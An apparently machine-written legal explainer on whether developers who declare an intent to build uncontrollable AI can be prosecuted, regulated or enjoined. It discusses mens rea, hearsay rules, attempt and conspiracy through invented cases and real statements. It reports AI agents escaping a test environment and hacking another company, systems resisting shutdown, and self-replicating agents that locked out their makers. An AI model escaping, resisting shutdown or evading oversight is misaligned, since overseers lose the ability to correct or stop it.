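# Legal treatment of developers who publicly declare intent to build uncontrollable AI

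## The question, three test cases and the legal terms

A developer declares an intent to build uncontrollable AI by stating publicly that they aim to build a system people cannot reliably stop, correct or confine. The legal question is what anyone can do with such a statement before the system harms somebody. A prosecutor might offer it as evidence of a crime, a regulator might treat it as a reason to refuse a licence, and a person who feels threatened might ask a judge to halt the work. Most law applies after an injury, when a court can assign blame. If nobody can switch the system off, the injury may be too large or too lasting for that to help much.

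A declaration of intent to build uncontrollable AI is easily confused with a prediction, a warning or an opinion. "AI will escape us one day" is a prediction. "We may be unable to control what we are building" is a warning, even when the developer says it. "People should make way for machines" is an opinion. Someone who says "we are going to build it, and nobody will be able to stop it" has declared an intent. Real statements often combine these, which causes much of the legal difficulty.

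The question became practical in 2026. In July, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* puts the number of agents at over a thousand. In September, legislators in the UK and the US proposed bans on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the House of Commons on 8 September. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a US bill on 23 September. Sanders based his case on the companies' own words, telling reporters that "If the leaders acknowledge they are losing control", it is irresponsible to let them carry on (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*,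 2026). Sanders was arguing for a new law, and it is much less clear whether a court could use such an admission to justify a prohibition under existing law.

### Three senses of "uncontrollable"

People use the word for three different properties, and a rule that catches one can miss the others.

A system can be uncontrollable because it has no off switch, meaning that its builder has kept no command, password or power cable that would shut it down. This depends on design rather than intelligence, so even a computer worm, a crude program that copies itself from machine to machine, can be uncontrollable in this sense. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a US bill that would require a "kill switch" in the most powerful models. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, supported the bill, saying that no existing law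 guarantees that companies can shut their systems down, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

A system may also have an off switch but be likely to resist or escape its use. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes Sobel telling the Commons that superintelligent AI would be capable of "resisting attempts to shut it down". How likely a system is to do this must be judged from tests and from incidents like the one in July. Resistance need not be dramatic, because a switch is of little use if people do not know they need it. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had got out.

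Another criterion is the power to defeat authorities who might try to intervene. The campaign group ControlAI drafted a UK bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Clause 3 of the published draft covers an AI system that can seriously damage national security because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. In the US, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, similarly includes any system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Both definitions depend on what the system could do, so they would cover a system with that much power even if it were perfectly obedient and its owner could turn it off at will.

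The US summary also counts a system as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. This test measures only ability, regardless of whether anyone can control the system. "Superintelligent" and "uncontrollable" therefore overlap in meaning but are not synonyms, and someone who declares an intent to build a superintelligent system has not necessarily declared an intent to build an uncontrollable one.

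The senses of "uncontrollable" also differ in how much a developer's declaration can prove. A developer's word is good evidence that a system will have no off switch, because the developer decides that. It is weaker evidence that the system will resist shutdown, because even the developer may have to test the system to find out. A claim that the system could defeat an army may be only a boast.

### Three invented cases

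The following cases are invented, and none of them describes a real person or firm. In all three, nobody has yet come to harm.

The essayist argues in print and in lectures that machines should replace people and that trying to keep AI under human control is a mistake. The essayist builds nothing and has no code, staff or rented computers. The essays and lectures express an opinion that may persuade others to build, but they don't state what the essayist is going to do.

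The small team announces on its website that it will release an agent, an AI program that acts on its own. The agent will pay for its own servers, copy itself onto new ones and have no off switch. The team then rents computing power and starts work. This is the clearest form of declared intent. The agent would be uncontrollable by design, and its copies would make it hard to confine even if somebody found a way to stop one. It would probably be far too weak to overpower a government. The team also falls below the levels of computing power or revenue at which AI safety laws apply.

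The large company says it is building superintelligence and admits that it may be unable to control the result. It would much rather keep control, and it employs people to work on the problem. It therefore intends to build superintelligence, and it foresees but does not intend that it might lose control. If control did fail, the system could be uncontrollable in the more serious ways, by resisting its makers and by having the power to defeat anyone who intervened.

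A legal rule that depends heavily on what people say will tend to apply to the small team first, because its statements are the most damning, even though the large company is far more able to cause a catastrophe.

### The four grades of fault

*Mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind", is the state of mind that a crime requires. The usual American scale for it has four grades and comes from the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on.

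*Purpose* means wanting the result. A boy throws a stone at a window because he would like to see it break.

*Knowledge* means being practically certain of the result without necessarily wanting it. A builder who knocks through a wall, practically certain that this will break the china in the neighbour's cabinet on the other side, acts with knowledge even if they regret the damage.

*Recklessness* means consciously taking a substantial and unjustified risk. For example, a driver who overtakes on a blind bend hopes the road is clear but knows it may not be.

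*Negligence* means failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. For example, a driver might reverse out of a drive without looking and never think about the children playing on the pavement. The Code requires a gross departure from reasonable care for a criminal conviction, so a lapse that would support a claim for damages may not be enough.

English criminal law uses the term "intention" where the Code uses "purpose", and a jury may find intention where the defendant knew that the result was virtually certain. Recklessness generally requires, as in the Code, that the defendant was aware of the risk.

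A grade of fault is always judged in relation to a particular act or result. The small team has announced that it intends to build an agent without an off switch, but offences such as murder or criminal damage concern harm, which the team has not said it intends. The announcement may show no more than recklessness about that harm, and perhaps not even that if the team sincerely believes the agent will be harmless. The large company is in one way worse placed, because it has publicly stated that it is aware of the risk, and awareness is often the hardest part of recklessness to prove. A prosecutor would still have to show that the risk was substantial and that running it was unjustified, and the company would point to the medicines and scientific discoveries it hopes for.

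Drafters can also redefine fault terms, so an offence's label is a poor guide to the fault it requires. Clause 8 of ControlAI's bill defines "reckless disregard" to include a person who "failed to give due consideration" to a substantial risk, where a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have given it due consideration. That wording could cover someone who never noticed the risk, which the Model Penal Code would class as negligence.

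### The need for an act

A guilty state of mind is not a crime unless it accompanies an act, the *actus reus*, which the prosecution must also prove. A person who decides to burn down a house but does nothing to carry out the plan has committed no offence. In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime to be addicted to narcotics, because it punished a condition without requiring any conduct. A failure to act can count as the act, but only if the person had a legal duty to act, such as a parent's duty to feed a child.

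Some crimes consist largely of words, such as a threat, an agreement to commit an offence, or a request that someone else commit one, but the words must be of the type that the offence describes. The essayist's book is neither a threat to anybody in particular nor an agreement with anybody, and writing it is not building an AI. The small team has gone beyond speech by renting computing power and working on it. Thousands of businesses sign the same rental contract, but the announcement makes this one look like a step towards building uncontrollable AI. The large company performs relevant acts every day and says so, but a prosecutor would have difficulty finding an offence that those acts fit.

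Some offences also require a result, as murder requires a death. Others do not, so a motorist can commit dangerous driving even on an empty road. Nobody has yet been harmed in the three cases, so a prosecutor could use only offences that need no harmful result. These include inchoate offences such as attempt and conspiracy, which are complete before the harm occurs.

### Criminal, civil and administrative law

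Criminal law is only one of the routes by which a declaration can have legal effect.

| Branch | Who acts | Proof needed | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Usually a public prosecutor | Beyond reasonable doubt | Prison, a fine, a criminal record |
| Civil | A person or body with a claim, sometimes the state | Usually, more likely than not | Damages, or an injunction ordering someone to do or stop something |
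| Administrative | An agency with powers under a statute | Varies with the statute; courts can review the decision | Refusal or loss of a licence, an order, a money penalty |

A statement that is not enough for one branch of law can be enough for another. A jury that doubts whether the small team meant its announcement must acquit. An agency deciding whether to trust the team with a licence could hold the announcement against it even if the team was only showing off. Civil claims often don't require bad intent either. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that English private law can make businesses and individuals liable for AI harm they did not intend and, in some settings such as product liability, for harm that was not their fault. But damages normally require a loss, and there has been none so far in the three cases.

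One statute can combine the branches. ControlAI's draft would punish developing a superintelligent system with up to life in prison, which is criminal law. It would also let a minister prescribe precautions and register suppliers of computing power, which is administrative law. Suppliers who fail in their monitoring duties would face a "civil penalty", a confusing term for money paid to the state without a criminal conviction. Lieu and Moran's kill-switch bill would work through an agency. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, and a company that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

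### Whether any law in force names the offence

As of early December 2026, no US federal or state statute, UK statute or EU law in force expressly makes it an offence to build uncontrollable AI.

In the United States, Congress has not passed a general law on advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on 4 December, one of them still a discussion draft. California, New York and then Illinois took a different approach and passed laws on the developers of the most capable models. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely mirroring California's. According to KPMG, all three laws require developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report critical incidents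 to the state, and Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit for large developers. California's act lists loss of control, where a model evades its developer, as one route to catastrophe, but the duties it imposes are still duties of disclosure. A developer breaks such a law by not publishing, not reporting or misstating the risk, so one who truthfully published a plan to build something dangerous would not break it by building.

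*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found on 18 November 2026 that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. Baroness Lloyd of Effra said for the government in November 2025 that AI "is already regulated in the UK" under a range of existing rules, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The two statements are compatible, since general rules can apply to AI developers without any of them dealing with control. The government has declined to support Sobel's bill, though Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that it was exploring narrower measures on national security. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for international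 agreement that humans must always retain control over AI systems, but the announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), contains no ban.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest. Its list of prohibited practices includes social scoring and some forms of manipulation, but not building uncontrollable AI. The Act does require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of them. A provider that ignores this duty could face an administrative fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That could matter to the large company, but the fine is for managing a risk badly and does not depend on whether the company wanted the risk or announced it.

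The conduct could be a crime even though no offence names it. No statute mentions pushing a piano off a roof, but doing so above a busy street is still a crime. Prosecutors would have to rely on offences written for other dangers and show that unfinished software is a danger of the same sort.

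## What developers have declared, and what a declaration proves

The developer's own words would be a large part of the evidence, whichever offence a prosecutor chose. Public statements about uncontrollable AI fall roughly into five kinds: predictions, admissions of risk by developers, advocacy, descriptions of a product's design, and declarations of intent. None of the most likely candidates published between 2001 and 2026 is a clear case of declared intent, although a project from 2024 comes close.

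### Predictions and advocacy

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, made a typical prediction in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: "I do think succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable." He argued that no single body governs humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time.

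Sutton is also a developer. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he co-founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. The prediction concerns humanity as a whole and could come true even if Oak Lab closed, so a prosecutor would be wrong to read it as the company's business plan.

Hugo de Garis comes a little closer, because he wrote about machines of the kind he was trying to build. He drafted *The Artilect War* (2001) while running a "brain builder" group at Utah State University. In a passage that appears in a game developers' forum thread, *Are you a Cosmist or a Terran?*, he rejects Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and says that real artificial brains "will not be controllable in an Asimovian way", because their circuits will be too complex for anyone to predict their behaviour.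 This prediction is close to an admission of risk, but he does not say that he wants the machines to escape control. In a later paper, he predicted that humanity would be bitterly divided over whether to build them.

Advocates predict the change and also say it would be good. On 10 July 2022 two pseudonymous writers, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a founding text of effective accelerationism, the movement for faster technological progress. A comment under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* quotes its statement that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", meaning that its supporters don't mind whether future minds are biological. This is a view about what matters, and it doesn't show what either writer was going to build.

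Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, likewise argues for a "worthy successor" to humanity. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition of one as an entity with more capability, intelligence and ability to survive than all of humanity, and therefore more moral value. On his podcast, *The Trajectory*, he asks guests how "we" should define and create one. By "we" he means humanity or its researchers, and he has announced no system of his own.

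Sutton has been an advocate too. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* says that AI "should be embraced with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces part of a Wall Street Journal essay in which he compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off. It would be easy to turn that question into a plan to build machines without off switches. But Sutton has also said that unrestricted autonomy would not suit every system, self-driving vehicles for example, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*

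These advocates resemble the invented essayist, and their words are poor evidence of what they themselves are about to do.

### Admissions of risk

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, wrote on X that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to get an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend), agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also wrote that the danger did not come from present models, as Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reported.

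Common Dreams quotes a third researcher, Samuel Marks, as saying that developers carry on regardless because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and a belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first.

The writer Cal Newport responded with an article titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The anger is understandable, but the title misdescribes Hubinger's statement. To threaten is to say that you will cause harm, or will do so unless somebody gives way. Hubinger described a harm he fears, and said he believed the company was trying its best. His words are evidence of what people at Anthropic foresee. Whether such foresight could amount to criminal recklessness depends on the offence.

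In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources, who said the companies' newest internal models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. The companies' official statements were milder. An Anthropic spokesperson said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and an OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow the company's releases.

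Companies have declared an intent to build superintelligence. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog that the company was turning its aim to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He did not say that it would be beyond control. Taken with the admissions, such a statement puts a real company in roughly the same position as the invented large company, which intends to build superintelligence although some of its staff doubt that they can control it.

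### Product descriptions, and the nearest thing to a declaration

The boldest language about AI free of human control comes from small projects linked to cryptocurrency. On 17 February 2026, according to CryptoRank, the developer Sigil Wen announced an AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". According to the project's documentation, Conway Research's *Automaton*, the agent creates a cryptocurrency wallet and pays for its own computing. It can edit its own code and, if it earns enough, create and fund a "child" agent with its own wallet.

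The phrase "No human operator required" in the documentation means that nobody has to run the agent, not that nobody can stop it. The agent halts when its money runs out. Its creator keeps "full audit rights" over changes to its code, and it is not supposed to be able to rewrite its set of rules, which begins with a ban on harming people. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected both to taking humans out of the loop and to the project's reliance on the infrastructure of large technology companies. The second objection suggests that a supplier could cut the agent off.

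Developers who call an agent "sovereign" may also be overstating its independence. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, explain that blockchain communities use the word for agents that hold their own cryptographic keys and pay for their own computing. The makers of Freysa, one such agent, listed "The First Truly Sovereign Agent" as a stage of their plan on OpenSea, a marketplace for digital assets. Yet onchainlu, in *Freysa*, describes a committee whose members must jointly approve any change to the agent, with human supervision at scheduled intervals. On another platform, Spore.fun, even the people who deploy agents cannot "unilaterally" terminate them, according to Hu and Rong. That is closer to uncontrollable AI, although several parties might still be able to terminate an agent together. It is also the researchers' description of the platform, so a court couldn't tell from it what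 any particular deployer intended.

The project that comes closest to declared intent is TEE_HEE, an agent released on 29 October 2024 by members of the AI group Nous Research and the cryptocurrency groups Teleport and Flashbots. It posted on Twitter every 30 minutes, and its makers wanted to prove that no human was writing the posts. They ran it inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. They gave the agent the passwords to an email account and a Twitter account. The agent then changed both passwords to new ones generated inside the sealed environment, removed any linked phone number and logged out every other session, so its makers could no longer get into either account.

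Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* announced, "we declare our pet rocks shall be truly self-operating". Unlike the other statements, this one concerns the speakers' own system and comes with a plan whose purpose is to give up control. But the plan was only to lock themselves out of a Twitter account for a week. The same post explains that the program would reveal the passwords after seven days, and that in the meantime its makers could "simply pull the power plug" on the one machine that ran it.

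The small team in the invented case promises an agent that copies itself and has no off switch, which is a bolder declaration than any of these real developers has made. A court would more often have to decide how much a mixed or qualified statement proves.

### How a declaration gets into evidence

American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. The usual objection is that the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement. But most declarations of intent are still admissible under two of the Federal Rules of Evidence.

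Rule 801(d)(2) covers a party's own statements when the opposing side offers them as evidence. If prosecutors charge the small team's founder, they can use his announcement against him, because a defendant has no need to cross-examine himself. This holds even if the words were not damaging when he wrote them. The founder could not use the rule to introduce his own reassuring remarks.

Rule 803(3) covers a statement of the speaker's state of mind at the time, including a motive, intent or plan, whichever side offers it. An example is "We are going to release an agent with no off switch." The rule doesn't cover "Our agent escaped last week" when offered to prove the escape, because that statement reports a memory. The statement could still be admitted against the person who wrote it under Rule 801(d)(2).

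The rule on plans goes back to *Mutual Life Insurance Co. v. Hillmon* (1892). Sallie Hillmon claimed on her husband John's life insurance after a man was shot dead at a campsite in Kansas. The insurers said that her husband was alive and the body was Frederick Adolph Walters's. They had letters in which Walters told his sister and his fiancée that he was about to leave Wichita with a man named Hillmon. The Supreme Court held that a jury could hear the letters, because Walters's plan to travel with Hillmon made it more likely that he had done so.

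Suppose an agent with no off switch is found on rented servers and nobody admits releasing it. The small team's announcement would help prove that the team released it. It would be much weaker evidence that nobody could stop the agent, since people often fail to build what they plan. Even the inference that the team released it calls for some caution, because the law professor Marianne Wesson, who reinvestigated *Hillmon* more than a century later, concluded that the dead man was probably John Hillmon after all.

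If one member of a team writes "Anna and I will release it on Friday", the statement is good evidence of the writer's own plan, but it is less clear that prosecutors can use it against Anna. The congressional committee that reviewed Rule 803(3) wanted such statements to prove only the speaker's later conduct, and courts have disagreed about whether to follow the committee. Using the statement against Anna would be easier if prosecutors could show that she had joined a conspiracy with the writer, because Rule 801(d)(2) also admits statements a conspirator makes during the conspiracy to further it.

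In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not stop prosecutors from using speech to prove the elements of a crime, motive or intent. Todd Mitchell, who was Black, had been discussing a film scene in which a white man beats a Black boy. He asked his friends whether they felt "hyped up to move on some white people", then pointed out a white boy, whom the group beat so badly that he spent four days in a coma. Wisconsin law allowed a longer sentence because Mitchell had chosen his victim by race, which his words helped to prove. The Court upheld the law unanimously.

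Mitchell's words mattered because they explained a beating. If the essayist only writes, a prosecutor has no act to connect with the essays. If the essayist later joins the small team and removes a shutdown command from its code, the essays become evidence that the removal was deliberate. Whether the state could punish the essayist for the essays themselves is a separate constitutional question. Opinions used as evidence must also bear on something in dispute. In *Dawson v. Delaware* (1992), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors should not have told a sentencing jury about a murderer's membership in a white racist prison gang because, on the evidence presented, it proved only his abstract beliefs.

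English courts reach similar results under different rules. In civil cases, the Civil Evidence Act 1995 makes hearsay admissible, and the judge decides how much weight to give it. In criminal cases, the Criminal Justice Act 2003 preserves an older rule that admits some statements about the speaker's own state of mind, including an intention. A statement adverse to the defendant who made it can also count as a confession, even if the defendant posted it publicly online rather than making it to the police.

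### Boasts and jokes

Even when a declaration is in evidence, the defence can argue that it wasn't sincere, and the behaviour of technology companies gives that argument some support. Artisan, a start-up that sells AI sales agents, put up billboards reading "Stop hiring humans", and its chief executive admitted that the company had designed the campaign to draw attention, according to Windows Central's *Stop hiring humans*. Developers can also exaggerate how autonomous their systems are. The promoters of a rival experiment wrote in *Setting Your Pet Brick Free* that humans had "killed" TEE_HEE's supposedly autonomous AI within one day. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues treat agents that can sustain themselves without people as an emerging prospect and examine the remaining technical barriers.

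Exaggeration weakens a statement as evidence of what a system can do more than as evidence of what its developer intends. A founder who tells investors that "nobody will be able to stop our agent" may be overstating the agent's abilities and still intend to make it unstoppable. The best check is what the developer did next. If engineers removed the shutdown command a week after the pitch, it matters less that the founder was exaggerating to attract investors.

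Defending a declaration as mere boasting can also lead to financial penalties. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay a combined $400,000 over false or misleading claims about their use of AI. If a company raised money by promising an unstoppable agent and then told a jury that the promise was just talk, it might win that case but face another for misleading investors.

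Ironic declarations are harder to interpret because their words can be clear without being meant. Replacement.AI, a parody of an AI start-up, announced on its website that it was "explicitly building machines" that would outdo the reader "at every task", as Futurism reported. On its face, this declares an intent to build superintelligence more plainly than most real companies have. When the company's billboards appeared in San Francisco in 2025, many people online at first took them for a serious pitch, according to Hoodline (2025). SFist (2025) reported that one billboard thanked artists for "donating" their life's work to the company's AI and ended with "Just uncompensated lmao", a hint that the campaign was satire.

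A court would look at the whole message and its setting. In the English case of *Chambers v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2012), Paul Chambers had tweeted that he would blow a snow-closed airport "sky high" if it did not reopen in time for his trip. Magistrates convicted him of sending a menacing message, but the High Court quashed the conviction because ordinary readers would have seen a silly joke. Chambers was charged over the message itself, whereas a developer's declaration might be used as evidence of another crime, but context matters in both situations. Replacement.AI made jokes and had no known product. The small team would find it much harder to say that it was joking, because it has rented computers and started work.

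### Who was speaking

Many of these declarations come from pseudonymous accounts. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires whoever offers a post as the defendant's to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is. A name and a photograph may not be enough. In *United States v. Vayner* (2014), a federal appeals court threw out a conviction because prosecutors had relied on a social media profile without adequate proof that the defendant had created it. Investigators can often connect an account to a person. In December 2023, *Forbes* identified the person behind the pseudonymous account Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, the founder of a computing hardware company, partly by comparing recordings of his voice, and Verdon confirmed it.

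When software is copied, it can be unclear whose statement a declaration is. Anyone who copies a project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, usually copies its introductory page too. The claim that Automaton needs no human operator therefore also appears under the account of a user who copied the project. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a statement counts as a party's own if the party showed that they adopted it or believed it to be true. Copying a project takes one click, so it is weak evidence of either. Using the copied words to raise money would be stronger evidence.

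Under Rule 801(d)(2), an employee's statement is admissible against a company if the employee made it while still employed and on a matter within the scope of the job, even without permission to speak. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic and was writing about alignment, so a court could well admit his posts against the company. Anthropic could point to his phrase "I personally think" to argue that he spoke for himself, which might reduce the statement's weight without keeping it out. Coxon had resigned before he posted, so this part of the rule would not cover his post, although he could testify about what he saw.

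The unnamed sources in Mills's article would be less useful in court than they have been in politics. A prosecutor relying on the article would have to overcome hearsay objections to both what the source told the journalist and what the journalist wrote. The prosecutor would also struggle to show that any particular source was an employee speaking about their own work. Investigators would do better to find the test records or persuade a source to testify.

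After a court admits an employee's statement as evidence, the company can still call other witnesses to contradict it or explain it away. Proving what an employee believed is also different from proving what the company intended. American federal law generally holds a company responsible for crimes that employees commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. English criminal law has traditionally required a guilty mind among the few people who direct the company, though in 2023 Parliament widened the test for economic crimes to include senior managers. A court would not easily treat one researcher's fears as the company's intention under either approach.

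### A change of mind

A declaration shows what somebody intended on the day they made it. A court may infer that the intention lasted, but the inference weakens with time and with any sign that the speaker reconsidered. The small team might post six months later that its agent will have an off switch after all. Under Rule 803(3), it could offer the new post as evidence of its new plan, even though the post helps its case. In *United States v. DiMaria* (1984), a man caught collecting stolen cigarettes told FBI agents as they approached that he had only come to get some cigarettes "real cheap". A federal appeals court held that the jury should have heard this, because it tended to show that he thought the cigarettes were untaxed rather than stolen. Other courts have been more suspicious of statements made after a suspect has had time to think, and a post that appeared the day after a subpoena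 would probably not persuade anyone.

Sometimes the qualification is in the original statement. If prosecutors read the jury only the sentence about self-operating pet rocks, TEE_HEE's makers could invoke Rule 106 to have the part about the power plug read too. The rule lets the other side insist on including any other part that the jury should, in fairness, consider at the same time.

The large company's earlier promises would be useful to both sides. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders has collected several such promises. In 2025 Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems outgrew the companies' ability to operate them safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. A company could offer its promise as evidence that it never meant to build anything uncontrollable. A prosecutor could reply that the company had worked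 out in advance when it ought to stop, and then ask the jury to consider what it did when it reached that point.

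## Attempt, conspiracy and acts of preparation

A prosecutor who wanted to charge a developer before anyone was hurt would probably start with the inchoate offences. The argument would run like this:

1. The developer intends a certain result.
2. Causing that result is a crime.
3. The developer has acted towards it.

The argument that a developer is guilty of attempt or conspiracy usually fails because no law in force forbids building an AI that people cannot stop. Inchoate offences depend on some other offence, such as murder or fraud, and nobody can be guilty of attempting something lawful. That remains true even if a public declaration supplies much of the proof of intention and a server rental or a body of code supplies the act.

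A prosecutor who argues that an unstoppable AI will kill people or destroy property, which are crimes, would still have to prove separately that the developer intended death or damage. The developer declared an intent to build an AI that can't be controlled, and such an AI might do nothing worse than post on social media until it ran out of money. Similarly, a man who opens a tiger's cage because he thinks animals should be free intends the tiger to escape. The danger is obvious, but it doesn't follow that he intends the tiger to eat a visitor.

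### Attempt and the substantial step

The US has no general federal law of attempt. Congress has outlawed attempts at particular crimes and left the courts to decide what counts as an attempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Attempt* (2025). Every state has a general attempt law, and most use the Model Penal Code as a guide. Section 5.01 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985, an annotated edition of the 1962 text) sets out three forms of attempt. A person may do something that would be a crime if the circumstances were as they believed, like a man who buys a television he wrongly believes to be stolen. They may do all they think necessary to cause a criminal result, like a poisoner whose parcel gets lost in the post. Or they may not have finished, but have taken a "substantial step" towards the crime.

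A substantial step must strongly corroborate the person's criminal purpose. The Code lists seven examples:

- lying in wait for the victim, or searching for or following them
- luring the victim to the place planned for the crime
- reconnoitring that place
- unlawfully entering a building, vehicle or enclosure where the crime is to happen
- possessing materials specially designed for the crime, or for which the person has no lawful use
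- possessing, collecting or making materials for the crime at or near the scene, with no lawful purpose
- getting an innocent person to carry out part of the crime.

If conduct on the list strongly corroborates the purpose, the judge must let a jury decide whether it amounts to an attempt.

The example closest to software is the possession of specially designed materials. Software written to break into a hospital's network might qualify, but rented computing power probably would not, nor would a program that is unusual only in lacking a shutdown command. The Code also has a lesser offence of possessing an "instrument of crime", such as a specially made burglar's tool, with the purpose of using it criminally. A prosecutor could try to apply this offence to the hospital software at an early stage, but would still have to identify the crime the developer meant to commit.

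A declaration cannot serve as the substantial step. In *United States v. Gladish* (2008), an appeals court reversed a man's conviction for attempting to entice a minor. He had proposed sex in an internet chat room to a government agent posing as a 14-year-old girl, and had discussed travelling to meet her but made no arrangements. Judge Richard Posner wrote that if talk were enough, a man who told a friend he was planning to rob a bank would be guilty of attempted robbery even if he often said such things and never acted. The substantial step separates people who pose real threats from those who are "all hot air". The same court later upheld the conviction of another man, Davey, who had made a more specific agreement and travelled to the meeting place, according to Marquette University Law School.

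Prosecutors might argue that acts further from completing the crime should count as a substantial step when the threatened harm is very large. The Congressional Research Service finds some support in the cases for allowing this distance to grow with the gravity of the offence. Buying equipment might therefore be enough if the plan were mass murder. But prosecutors would still need to prove the plan, because this argument changes only how early an attempt can begin.

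English law generally imposes liability for attempt at a later stage than the Model Penal Code does. The *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man entered a school without permission and left behind a bag containing a knife, rope and tape. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had not yet approached any pupil. Under the Model Penal Code, the unlawful entry and the contents of the bag could have been enough to send the case to a jury. By the English standard, most of building an AI would be preparation, and an attempt might begin only when somebody was about to release it.

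The Model Penal Code gives a defence to someone who completely and voluntarily abandons the crime, but federal courts don't recognise this defence once a person has taken a substantial step. The Code's defence doesn't cover someone who stops because the police are closing in or who is waiting for a better moment.

### Agreements and requests

Conspiracy can begin much earlier than attempt. Under section 5.03 of the Code, people conspire when they agree that one or more of them will commit a crime, or agree to help plan or commit it, with the purpose of bringing it about. For most crimes, at least one of them must also do an "overt act" to carry out the agreement. For the gravest felonies, such as murder, the agreement alone is enough. The overt act does not have to be criminal, and Open Textbooks for Hong Kong notes that it can be planning or preparation too slight to count as an attempt.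 Registering a web address might be enough. English law requires no overt act for any conspiracy.

A lone developer can therefore go further than a team before committing an offence, although a team might be easier to stop because its members could disagree or talk to the police. A member who only resigned from the project could not use the Code's defence of renunciation, which requires the member to thwart the plan.

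Section 5.03 requires purpose, so someone who helps conspirators, such as a company that rents them servers, does not join the conspiracy merely by knowing their plan. The members must also share a criminal aim. Ten engineers who agree to build an AI with no off switch may have done hundreds of overt acts, but they haven't conspired to commit a crime unless their plan includes one.

Solicitation is the offence of asking somebody else to commit a crime. The Code covers a person who commands, encourages or requests another to engage in specific criminal conduct, with the purpose of getting the crime committed. The federal offence covers only felonies involving physical force against people or property, and the circumstances, such as an offer of payment, must strongly confirm that the person was serious. A developer who says "Somebody should build the machines that will replace us" is not asking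 anyone to commit a crime.

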